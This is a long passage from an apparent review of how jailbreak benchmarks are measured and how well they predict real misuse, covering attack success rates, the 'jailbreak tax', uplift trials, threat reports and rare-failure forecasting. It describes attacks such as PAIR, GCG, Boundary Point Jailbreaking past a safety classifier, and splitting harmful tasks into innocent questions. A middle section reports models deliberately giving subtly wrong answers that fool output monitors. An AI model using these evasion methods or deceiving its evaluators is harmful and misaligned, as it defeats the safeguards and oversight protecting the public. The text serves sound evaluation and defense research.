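Even two rates that measure the same quantity may not be comparable. Wan and colleagues also applied HarmBench's classifier to their answers and got a success rate of 4.4%, while Mazeika and colleagues got 31.8% with that classifier. Both teams judged one answer per request. Chance can't explain the difference, since the 95% interval for 4.4% of 520 requests is only about 3% to 7%. The requests were different, and the search settings or chat formats may have been too, but the two rates alone aren't enough to tell which of these mattered.

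### What a report has to state

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing success rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. Readers often can't check the first condition because a paper doesn't define success. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 didn't define harmfulness and only five had developed their own definition.

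For others to compare a rate, the report needs to state:

- whether it counts single answers, requests with at least one success in K answers, or requests broken by at least one of several attacks;
- whether the tester found or chose the attack using the same model and requests as in the final test;
- the exact requests, the number of successes and a confidence interval;
- the largest number of answers allowed per request, the average number used and the rule for stopping;
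- the number of separate searches, the calls to other models and the computation used;
- the model version, system prompt, chat format, temperature and maximum answer length;
- the judge, its instructions and cut-off, its error rates for each model and attack, and whether it also guided the search;
- the success rate of unmodified requests with the same settings and the same number of answers.

The tester should also save every prompt, answer and verdict in order. Others can then work out the success rate for fewer attempts, apply another judge or run a paired test. If the saved data is missing or not detailed enough, they usually have to repeat the experiment, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with earlier work.

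## Checking whether the answer would help a wrongdoer

Suppose an attack gets this answer from the model trained never to explain pancakes: "Whisk 200 grams of flour with 300 millilitres of milk, two eggs and four tablespoons of salt, then fry each pancake for twenty minutes." The model didn't refuse, and its answer is specific and might convince someone who has never cooked, but the pancakes would be inedible. StrongREJECT's judge could still give the answer a high score, because it rates how specific and convincing an answer is.

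Wrong answers like this are common in real tests. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) reports that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, meaning fluent text that the model has made up. They are also hard to catch when the subject is dangerous. Checking instructions for a weapon, for example, takes an expert and sometimes an experiment that would be unsafe to run.

### Harmless questions with known answers

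In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how useful jailbroken answers are without producing anything dangerous. They made models refuse questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Most of the questions were ones that models normally answer: school maths problems, competition maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP.

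They made the models refuse in three ways:

- A system prompt told the model not to answer questions on the subject. With this instruction, the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters refused 99.6% of the school maths problems.
- Further training taught the model to refuse the subject. Two Llama models then refused about 95% of the problems.
- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the safety training it already had. They reworded the problems to be about crimes and weapons, for example by asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb, and Claude refused 93% of them.

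The strange wording in the third method might cause mistakes by itself, so as a control the researchers also rewrote each problem to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in this form.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Here "accuracy before" is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and "accuracy after" is its accuracy under attack, counting only the questions it answered. The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally solved 94% of the school problems. The highest tax from any attack in the system-prompt version of the test was 91%, which means that the attacked model solved only about 8% of the problems it answered.

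That attack was PAIR, whose tax reached 92% in other experiments. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR reduced the model's accuracy by more than 80%, while translation into other languages and TAP, a method related to PAIR, each reduced it by more than 40%. Countering the system prompt with new instructions didn't reduce accuracy. Retraining the model to answer again reduced it only slightly, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. Since some attacks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, the refusal training can't have caused the losses.

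The wrong answers could look plausible. In one problem about a worker's pay, the attacked model explained its reasoning in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20.

PAIR may do so badly partly because its second model changes the question while rewording it. Nikolić and colleagues instructed TAP's rewording model to keep the core of the question unchanged, yet TAP was still one of the two attacks that reduced accuracy most on the school problems. If the model followed that instruction, altered questions can't fully explain the lost accuracy.

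An attack's success rate didn't predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the problems, but attacks on this model cut accuracy by up to 26%. Many-shot jailbreaking worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one experiment, but the answers it did get were about as accurate as the original model's. A tester therefore needs both numbers, and multiplying them gives the share of requests that produce a correct answer:

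| | Requests answered | Answers that are correct | Requests with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Attack B | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Attack A scores three times as high as attack B on the usual success rate, but it is about a third as useful to someone who needs correct answers.

The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when an attack gets past its refusals, is less reliable for attacks that seldom work. Accuracy before the attack is measured on every question, but accuracy afterwards is measured only on the questions the model answered. If an attack works on a fifth of the questions and those happen to be easy, the tax will look smaller than it is.

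### An earlier result that disagrees

Souly and colleagues found in early 2024 that attacks can make models less capable. Some cut GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 78% to 35%. These figures exclude answers that didn't choose any of the options.

Later that year, the same team tested 37 attacks in two situations where the model had no reason to refuse, so any drop in answer quality had to come from a loss of ability. They applied the attacks to harmful requests sent to Dolphin, an open model without safety training, and to 171 MMLU questions sent to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower answer quality the most.

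Nikolić and colleagues found no such relationship among their eight attacks, possibly because Souly and colleagues measured refusals in this experiment by matching phrases. An attack that made a model babble would have seemed good at preventing refusals while ruining the answers. A few such attacks would be enough to produce the relationship that Souly and colleagues found.

The two teams also got different results for PAIR. Souly and colleagues ranked it among the most effective attacks they tested, while Nikolić and colleagues found that it worsened the model's answers the most. This could be because many harmful requests have many acceptable answers, so rewording the request makes little difference, whereas a maths problem has only one. Or StrongREJECT's judge may have given high scores to answers that were confident and wrong. We can't tell from either experiment which explanation is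 right.

### Stronger models lose less

The newest measurements give less reason to expect that attacks will make a model's answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested 28 attacks on five of the company's Claude models. Most of the attacks came from experienced people trying to break the company's deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguised the question in a code. The researchers applied each attack to harmless questions from five biology and science tests, and tried ten ways of asking for the answer to find the one that preserved the most accuracy.

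Under attack, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. With that much thinking, Opus 4.6 did better under attack on every test than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, did without an attack.

This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found about the same tax on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But their attacks with the highest tax used a language model to reword the question, and none of the 28 attacks on Claude did. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues read transcripts from one of the tests, they found that Opus 4.5 could decode several codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. But no model, however strong, can recover a detail that a rewording model has left out, so PAIR quite possibly still makes current models' answers much worse.

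Attacks that leave the question readable reduce a model's accuracy the least. GCG, which only adds a suffix, barely lowered the accuracy of any of the models. The most worrying case was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets a prompt past the separate classifier guarding a model. It lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2% and got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful test prompts past the classifier, depending on the model. Running the search longer to find text that better evaded the classifier didn't make the answers worse.

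An attack that barely reduces a model's accuracy isn't dangerous if it fails to get an answer, and most of the 28 attacks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The attacks also reduced accuracy more on questions that required more reasoning. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their accuracy on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended on it least. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only five tests and they also differed in subject and length. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, some of the attacks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average.

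Zhu, Wang and colleagues recommend that developers stop arguing that a model is safe because attacks damage its answers. This is sound advice, since a wrongdoer needs only one easy attack that works. But the models in their experiment would have answered the questions without an attack, so it can't show how accurate a model's answers are when it recognises a request as harmful.

### Models that don't know, and models that mislead

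A model may also give a useless answer because it never had the knowledge. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether models know how to commit real crimes or only imitate the way dangerous text sounds. They tested the models' knowledge directly, without jailbreaks, and found that jailbreak success rates didn't match what the models knew. They also found that model judges tended to base their verdicts on toxic language. A made-up answer from a jailbroken model can therefore count as a success because it sounds sinister.

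Testers shouldn't assume that current models have equally limited knowledge. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A model that could answer correctly may also give a wrong answer on purpose. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors or are harmless in practice. The pancake recipe with four tablespoons of salt would be an example if the model had included that much salt to spoil the pancakes.

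These answers fooled every output-based monitor that the researchers tried, so a jailbreak test would count them as successful attacks and make the model look more dangerous than it is. More capable models were better at producing them. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its answer, did detect them. The probe requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a closed model don't have.

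Deliberately useless answers waste an attacker's time, but developers can't rely on them as a defence, because Panfilov and colleagues found no clear reason why some models give them and others don't, even within the same family. A model that mistakes an innocent request for a harmful one could also mislead the user who made it.

The remedy depends on why an answer is wrong, and a tester can combine the methods above to find out:

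| Cause of the wrong answer | What a tester would see |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | A version without refusal training also gets the question wrong when asked directly |
| The attack damaged the answer | The same attack lowers accuracy on harmless questions of similar difficulty |
| The model misled the attacker | The attack barely affects harmless questions, but accuracy falls when the same questions are reworded to look harmful |

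Usually, only the developer and outsiders it trusts with an unrestricted version of the model can run the first check. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers this kind of access.

### Uplift

Even a correct answer may not help a wrongdoer much. If the first result of a web search gives the same pancake recipe, the attacker has gained nothing by breaking the model. Uplift is the gain in what people can do with a model, compared with what they could do using a search engine or the models already available. One common measure is a ratio:

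uplift = success rate with the model / success rate without it

If 60 out of 100 people make good pancakes with the model's help and 50 out of 100 do so with a search engine, the uplift is 1.2. An uplift of 1 means the model helped no more than the search engine.

Measuring how much a model would help a wrongdoer requires human participants, because the benefit depends on what people ask, whether they notice mistakes and what hands-on skills they have. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

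*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks, which together stood in for a procedure that could be misused. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

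The prespecified main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would probably not have detected the difference.

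Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. On the task of growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a 1.4-fold uplift for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had left the planned one with little statistical power, so it deserves less weight. The AI group also got further through the steps of the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

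The models often gave wrong details about the materials that participants needed. People in the AI group requested their first materials sooner than the other group did, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same work. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future than it would be if a lack of hands-on skill were the only obstacle, since better models might not change much in that case. Only another trial could show how much more accurate advice would improve the results in the laboratory.

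Work on a computer gives a very different picture. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The table compares this with the laboratory trial and with two older trials described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). In each of them, the comparison group had only the internet:

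| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | 100 people | Questions about creating a biological threat | At most a slight gain, not significant |
| RAND, a research institute | 15 teams | Plans for an attack | No significant difference |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Core tasks completed by 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

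The older trials used much weaker models, so the last two rows are the better comparison. They suggest that the gain is far larger for answering questions than for carrying out the procedure. Zhang, Knight and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with novices can therefore underestimate what someone more skilled at using the same models would achieve.

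The choice of comparison group can hide uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used Beam, a new model, to plan a hypothetical biological weapon, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and with so few people, a single unusual plan could shift a group's average considerably. No group worked without a model, so the comparison can't support the report's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift.

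Comparing a new model with an existing one helps answer the narrower question of how much its release would add to what people can already get. But if every developer makes only this comparison, large changes can go unnoticed. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 10% over the one before. A trial with 20 people would almost certainly miss each of these increases, but novices using the fifth model would be 61% more likely to succeed than before the first (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

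## Relating test scores to misuse of deployed models

A benchmark score predicts misuse if people misuse models more often, or do more harm with them, when those models have higher attack success rates. Psychologists call this predictive validity. A driving test has predictive validity if people who barely pass later have more crashes than people who pass easily.

To check this for chat models, researchers would need success rates for many models, measured in the same way before release, and a fair count of the misuse that followed. A fair count is hard to get because companies may catch different shares of the misuse. Suppose that 100 people misuse one company's model and the company catches 50, while 200 people misuse a rival's model and the rival catches 10. The published records would make the first model look five times as bad, although twice as many people misused the second. A popular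 model will also have more misuse simply because it has more users, so researchers would have to compare rates, not totals.

Differences in capability make the comparison harder still. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, by the company's account, Anthropic gave models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, lighter biology safeguards because it judged them far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can't say the same of its current models, so it restricts them more. The older models might well be easier to break in a refusal test, but a skilled wrongdoer would get more help from the newer ones. So even among one company's models, one that attacks succeed against more often can be less dangerous.

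Without such a study, the evidence is indirect, mostly developers' accounts of the misuse they caught and experiments meant to forecast how models will behave once deployed.

### From a successful attack to harm

Most benchmarks test a model by itself, without the filters, monitoring and account rules that surround it when the public uses it. For a jailbreak to cause harm, someone has to want a harmful answer, get the model to give it, get it past the filters, and act on it before anyone intervenes. The answer also has to be good enough to work. The attack success rate usually measures only whether the model gives the answer.

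Suppose that two companies have each trained a model never to explain pancakes. Attacks succeed on 40% of attempts against model A and 10% against model B. Model A sits behind a filter that stops 99% of the recipes it produces, and model B has no filter:

| Out of 1,000 attempts | Model A, with filter | Model B, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes the model writes | 400 | 100 |
| Recipes the filter stops | 396 | 0 |
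| Recipes the attacker receives | 4 | 100 |

Model A has four times the success rate, but its users receive one twenty-fifth as many recipes. It would still be the safer system with a much weaker filter, as long as the filter stopped more than 75% of the recipes. At exactly 75%, Model A's 40% success rate would result in users receiving recipes on 10% of attempts, the same as with the other model.

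The filter helps in another way if the company tracks who sets it off. An attacker needs 250 attempts on average to get one recipe from model A, and by then the filter will have stopped about 99 others. If the company closes an account after ten blocked recipes, an attacker with one account has only a 9.6% chance of getting a recipe first (1 − 0.99¹⁰), while an attacker using model B can keep trying.

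All of this assumes that the filter works equally well against every attack, which is unlikely when attackers can design attacks to get past it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, described earlier, got at least 92% of test prompts past Anthropic's classifier. If an attack on model A had the same effect, about 37% of attempts would produce a recipe that reached the attacker, and model A would be much more dangerous than the other model. Testers therefore have to attack the filter too, because its average performance is no more informative than a model's average refusal rate.

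### What recorded misuse looks like

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian influence campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that was mainly about the war between the US and Iran. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), these were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact.

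NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russian operators mainly had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors, and that fake material was a minority of the work. They also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. But human researchers wrote much of what the campaign's sham research centre published. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they were local and apparently did not know whom they were working for.

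The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, then used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered.

The most successful part of the Iranian campaign therefore relied on improving pieces of writing, one of the most ordinary uses of a chat model. A model could refuse every request in AdvBench and still have polished all of those articles. Refusing to edit political articles would stop some propaganda, but it would also stop a great deal of honest journalism.

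Earlier cases show the same mix of ordinary and suspicious requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covers a user associated with Chinese law enforcement.

| Case | Requests that look ordinary | Requests that look suspicious by themselves |
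|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign | Reports to superiors | Fake leaked documents, scripts for recordings |
| Iranian campaign | Polishing articles, pitches to editors | Batches of political comments |
| Chinese campaign about data centres | Comic strips on electricity prices, work reports, formatting data | Insults aimed at a dissident |
| Chinese campaign about tariffs | Political cartoons, work reports | Comments with anti-Jewish tropes, a system to monitor people's posts |
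| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | Editing status reports | A plan to discredit Japan's prime minister |

ChatGPT refused to write the personal attacks on the dissident or to plan the campaign against the prime minister. When asked about the monitoring system, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Refusal training made a difference in these cases, and a benchmark with similar requests would have been relevant. But the model wrote the anti-Jewish comments, and OpenAI doesn't mention any jailbreak. For misuse of this kind, a test that sends harmful requests as written is probably more informative than a GCG search.

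A user who is refused may also turn to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people running malicious operations may use different models at different stages. The effect of one model's refusal on a campaign therefore depends partly on whether other models comply, which a single model's score doesn't measure.

### Cybercrime is closer to the benchmarks

Cyber misuse looks more like what benchmarks test. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and about 65% had used it to disguise files or code. Such requests break developers' rules more clearly than a request to edit an article does, and cybercrime is one of the subjects in HarmBench.

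Even so, about 80% of these users had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The median account used Claude for 16 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of cyberattacks. A benchmark that scores one answer to one request covers only a small part of such an operation.

It may also miss what makes the operation dangerous. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored 100. It had used 30 techniques, but dozens of accounts with medium scores had each used about as many. The group stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

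The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack worked, so successful attacks may not have become more common at the same rate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at stages from reconnaissance to data theft. None of the reported misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, except for one case in which someone was trying to copy a model's abilities.

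The stronger safeguards on those models may explain the record, but the models were also newer, so people had had less time to misuse them, and the company may have missed some cases. A low success rate for Fable on a benchmark would match the record, but so would a ranking of models by release date.

### Who is missing from the record

Threat reports contain only the cases that a company detected and chose to publish. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because there was enough detail about what those users had done. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Neither collection can show what share of all misuse takes a given form.

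Threat reports probably overrepresent careless users. The Russian operators described their campaign to ChatGPT when they asked it to write reports about the campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. A more careful group that used ChatGPT only to correct its grammar might never have appeared in a threat report.

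Companies also know little about how people use models that run on their own computers. OpenAI found that the Chinese strategy behind some of these operations emphasises open models that operators run themselves. If people who need a model that won't refuse them turn to open ones, the misuse that developers of closed models record will look milder than misuse as a whole.

The record includes some campaigns that had real effects without needing a jailbreak. But because of these gaps, it can't establish that jailbreaks are rare, since a good jailbreak could be one reason a case never came to light.

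### Whether real attackers use gradients

Before chat models became popular, the security researchers Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms.

When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they described their search for real cases. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient attack. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a neural network used to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small number of the others,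 the researchers found decades-old tricks.

This is good evidence that simple methods can work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use complicated ones. The researchers examined pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the sample would have missed any fake page that the detector confidently classified as safe. An incident database also might not record how an attacker found a trick. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

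The evidence also predates GCG. An attacker can now download a search program or copy a finished prompt without understanding gradients, so using such a method takes less effort than it once did, though probably still more than asking a model for help with an article.

Their argument about the resources an attack requires has held up better. An attacker will normally choose the working method that takes the least money and time, and researchers mostly measure this by counting queries. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. In a 2021 competition to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. But the third-place team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so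 an attacker in a hurry might reasonably prefer the method with more queries.

A jailbreak that needs five answers from the model in a benchmark may still have taken a week of expert work to prepare. A test would better predict who could carry out the attack if it recorded the hours of skilled work before the first success.

### Harm spread over innocent questions

Ordinary benchmarks miss some misuse because no single request is harmful. In the pancake example, a user could ask how much milk turns 200 grams of flour into a pourable batter, what an egg does to a batter, and how hot a pan must be to brown butter. The model answers all three questions because the user never asks for pancakes. A perfect judge would find no recipe in any of the answers, so the attack success rate would be 0% even though the user can now make pancakes.

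A test that sends one request at a time can't detect misuse in which the user combines several answers into a recipe. A better judge wouldn't help, because the user puts the answers together outside the conversation that the judge sees. Brown and colleagues give a real example from a threat report, in which people used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

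To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has two models. One is strong but refuses harmful requests. The other is weak but unrestricted, and runs on the attacker's own computer. The weak model breaks the harmful task into innocent-looking questions for the strong model, then combines the answers. The researchers compared this with four jailbreaks on their 50 multiple-choice biology questions, allowing 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly:

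| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Task split into questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 is much harder to misuse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet through jailbreaks, but about as easy to misuse when the attacker splits the task into smaller questions. GPT-5 refused nearly all of the original questions but answered 48.3% of the smaller ones, so its low jailbreak score was a poor predictor of misuse by splitting the task.

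The gap for GPT-5 is smaller than it looks, though. A random guess among four options is right about 25% of the time, and the weak model can always guess. A refused jailbreak counts as a wrong answer, although a real attacker could guess after a refusal too. If all of GPT-5's failures under the best jailbreak were refusals, guessing would raise the jailbreak's score from 18.7% to about 39%. Splitting the task would still score higher, by about 12 points instead of 32, but with only 50 questions, a difference of that size could depend on the choice of questions.

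Brown and colleagues also found the split questions much harder to identify as misuse than jailbreak prompts. Most split questions produced activity inside a Llama 3 model similar to that produced by harmless biology questions, while the activity from jailbreaks was more like that from openly harmful questions. Splitting a task into more pieces made the pieces look more innocent.

They propose that companies keep a record of each user's past questions and answers and look for harm in the whole sequence. They call this a stateful defence and report promising results. A user can try to avoid it by switching accounts, and the company has to keep and examine more of its customers' conversations. Developers already do some of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach that focuses more on patterns of behaviour than on isolated exchanges with a model. A benchmark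 made of single requests can't measure how much such a defence helps, because it has no sequences for the defence to examine.

### The case for using benchmarks to predict misuse

Benchmark results are still relevant to misuse. A successful attack on a deployed model proves that the weakness exists, and anyone who has the prompt can use it. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they were dangerous whether or not any criminal had thought of the method. The developers had good reason to fix the weakness before one did, because it would have appeared in the threat reports only after people had been harmed.

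Test scores are most closely connected to real misuse for open-weight models. A company can put a filter in front of a closed model, but someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without one. A white-box test, which seems artificial for a closed model, therefore matches a wrongdoer's actual conditions, because the tester and the wrongdoer have the same weights and can run the same search.

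An attacker can also retrain an open model to stop refusing, which the test may leave out. A low success rate under GCG is therefore only weak evidence that the model can't be misused, though a high one is good evidence that it can. To predict how much harm an open model could do, it is usually more informative to measure what it can do without refusals than how long it resists a particular search.

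### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A test with 1,000 prompts can also be too small to catch rare failures. If one prompt in 50,000 gets a harmful answer, the test will probably find none, but a product with millions of users will have many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from prompts that failed in the test.

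Jones and colleagues use the chance that a prompt the model has refused would work on another try, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. For a fixed target output, anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate it without sampling until the prompt succeeds. Among 1,000 failed prompts, a few will have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and the researchers use those few to estimate the highest probability among 100,000 prompts.

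Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, which is roughly the highest to expect among n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that in many cases

−log p(n) = c / n^k

where c and k are constants. On a suitable graph this is a straight line, so the researchers fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. Suppose that the best of 100 questions to the pancake model has a 0.01% chance of producing a recipe and the best of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The value of −log p(n) has then fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with every further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

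| Number of questions | −log p(n) | Chance of a recipe from the best question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts asking for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

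That is useful for something so rare, but the margin of error is wide. A forecast of 1% counts as a hit if the true value is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were very far off. Many of those misses involved probabilities so small that the error would not matter in practice. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

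Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would write one exact sentence, which takes a single run of the model to calculate but is a poor measure of harm. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that suggested a useful answer. Their forecasts of whether the best prompt would work more than half the time were correct 75% of the time. The keyword can also appear in a wrong answer, so this too was only a rough test of usefulness.

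The main weakness of forecasting from ordinary prompts is that it assumes people will use the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who don't adapt, while real ones notice what fails and try something else. An optimised search such as GCG does adapt, but Jones and colleagues point out that it may find a failure so rare that it would never come up in practice, or miss a common one because it searched in the wrong place. A tester can learn more by using both methods, since forecasting covers careless or casual users and the search covers some of the determined ones.

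In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue that current tests look for dangerous inputs and neglect the small chance that an ordinary input will produce a dangerous output. When people query models billions of times a day, even a very small chance leads to some dangerous outputs.

### Comparing a public test with private use

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll asked in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* whether outsiders could estimate how often a model misbehaves without seeing users' private conversations. They compared a public test directly with what happens in use.

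They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They removed the last answer from each conversation and had each of five newer models write a replacement. A judge model then checked the new answers for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. They compared how often each behaviour appeared with how often it appeared in at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

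Predictions from the public conversations were fairly close to the real rates. The average error was a factor of 3.6, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. That accuracy is impressive given that the data was two or three years old and the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000. But with errors of this size, the method can't reliably distinguish two models if one misbehaves twice as often as the other.

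Some of the success comes from predicting which problems are common and which are rare, but a buyer choosing between models needs to know which model has a given problem more often. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models separately for each kind of behaviour, the public and private rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The public test was clearly better than guessing, but it often put some of the models in the wrong order.

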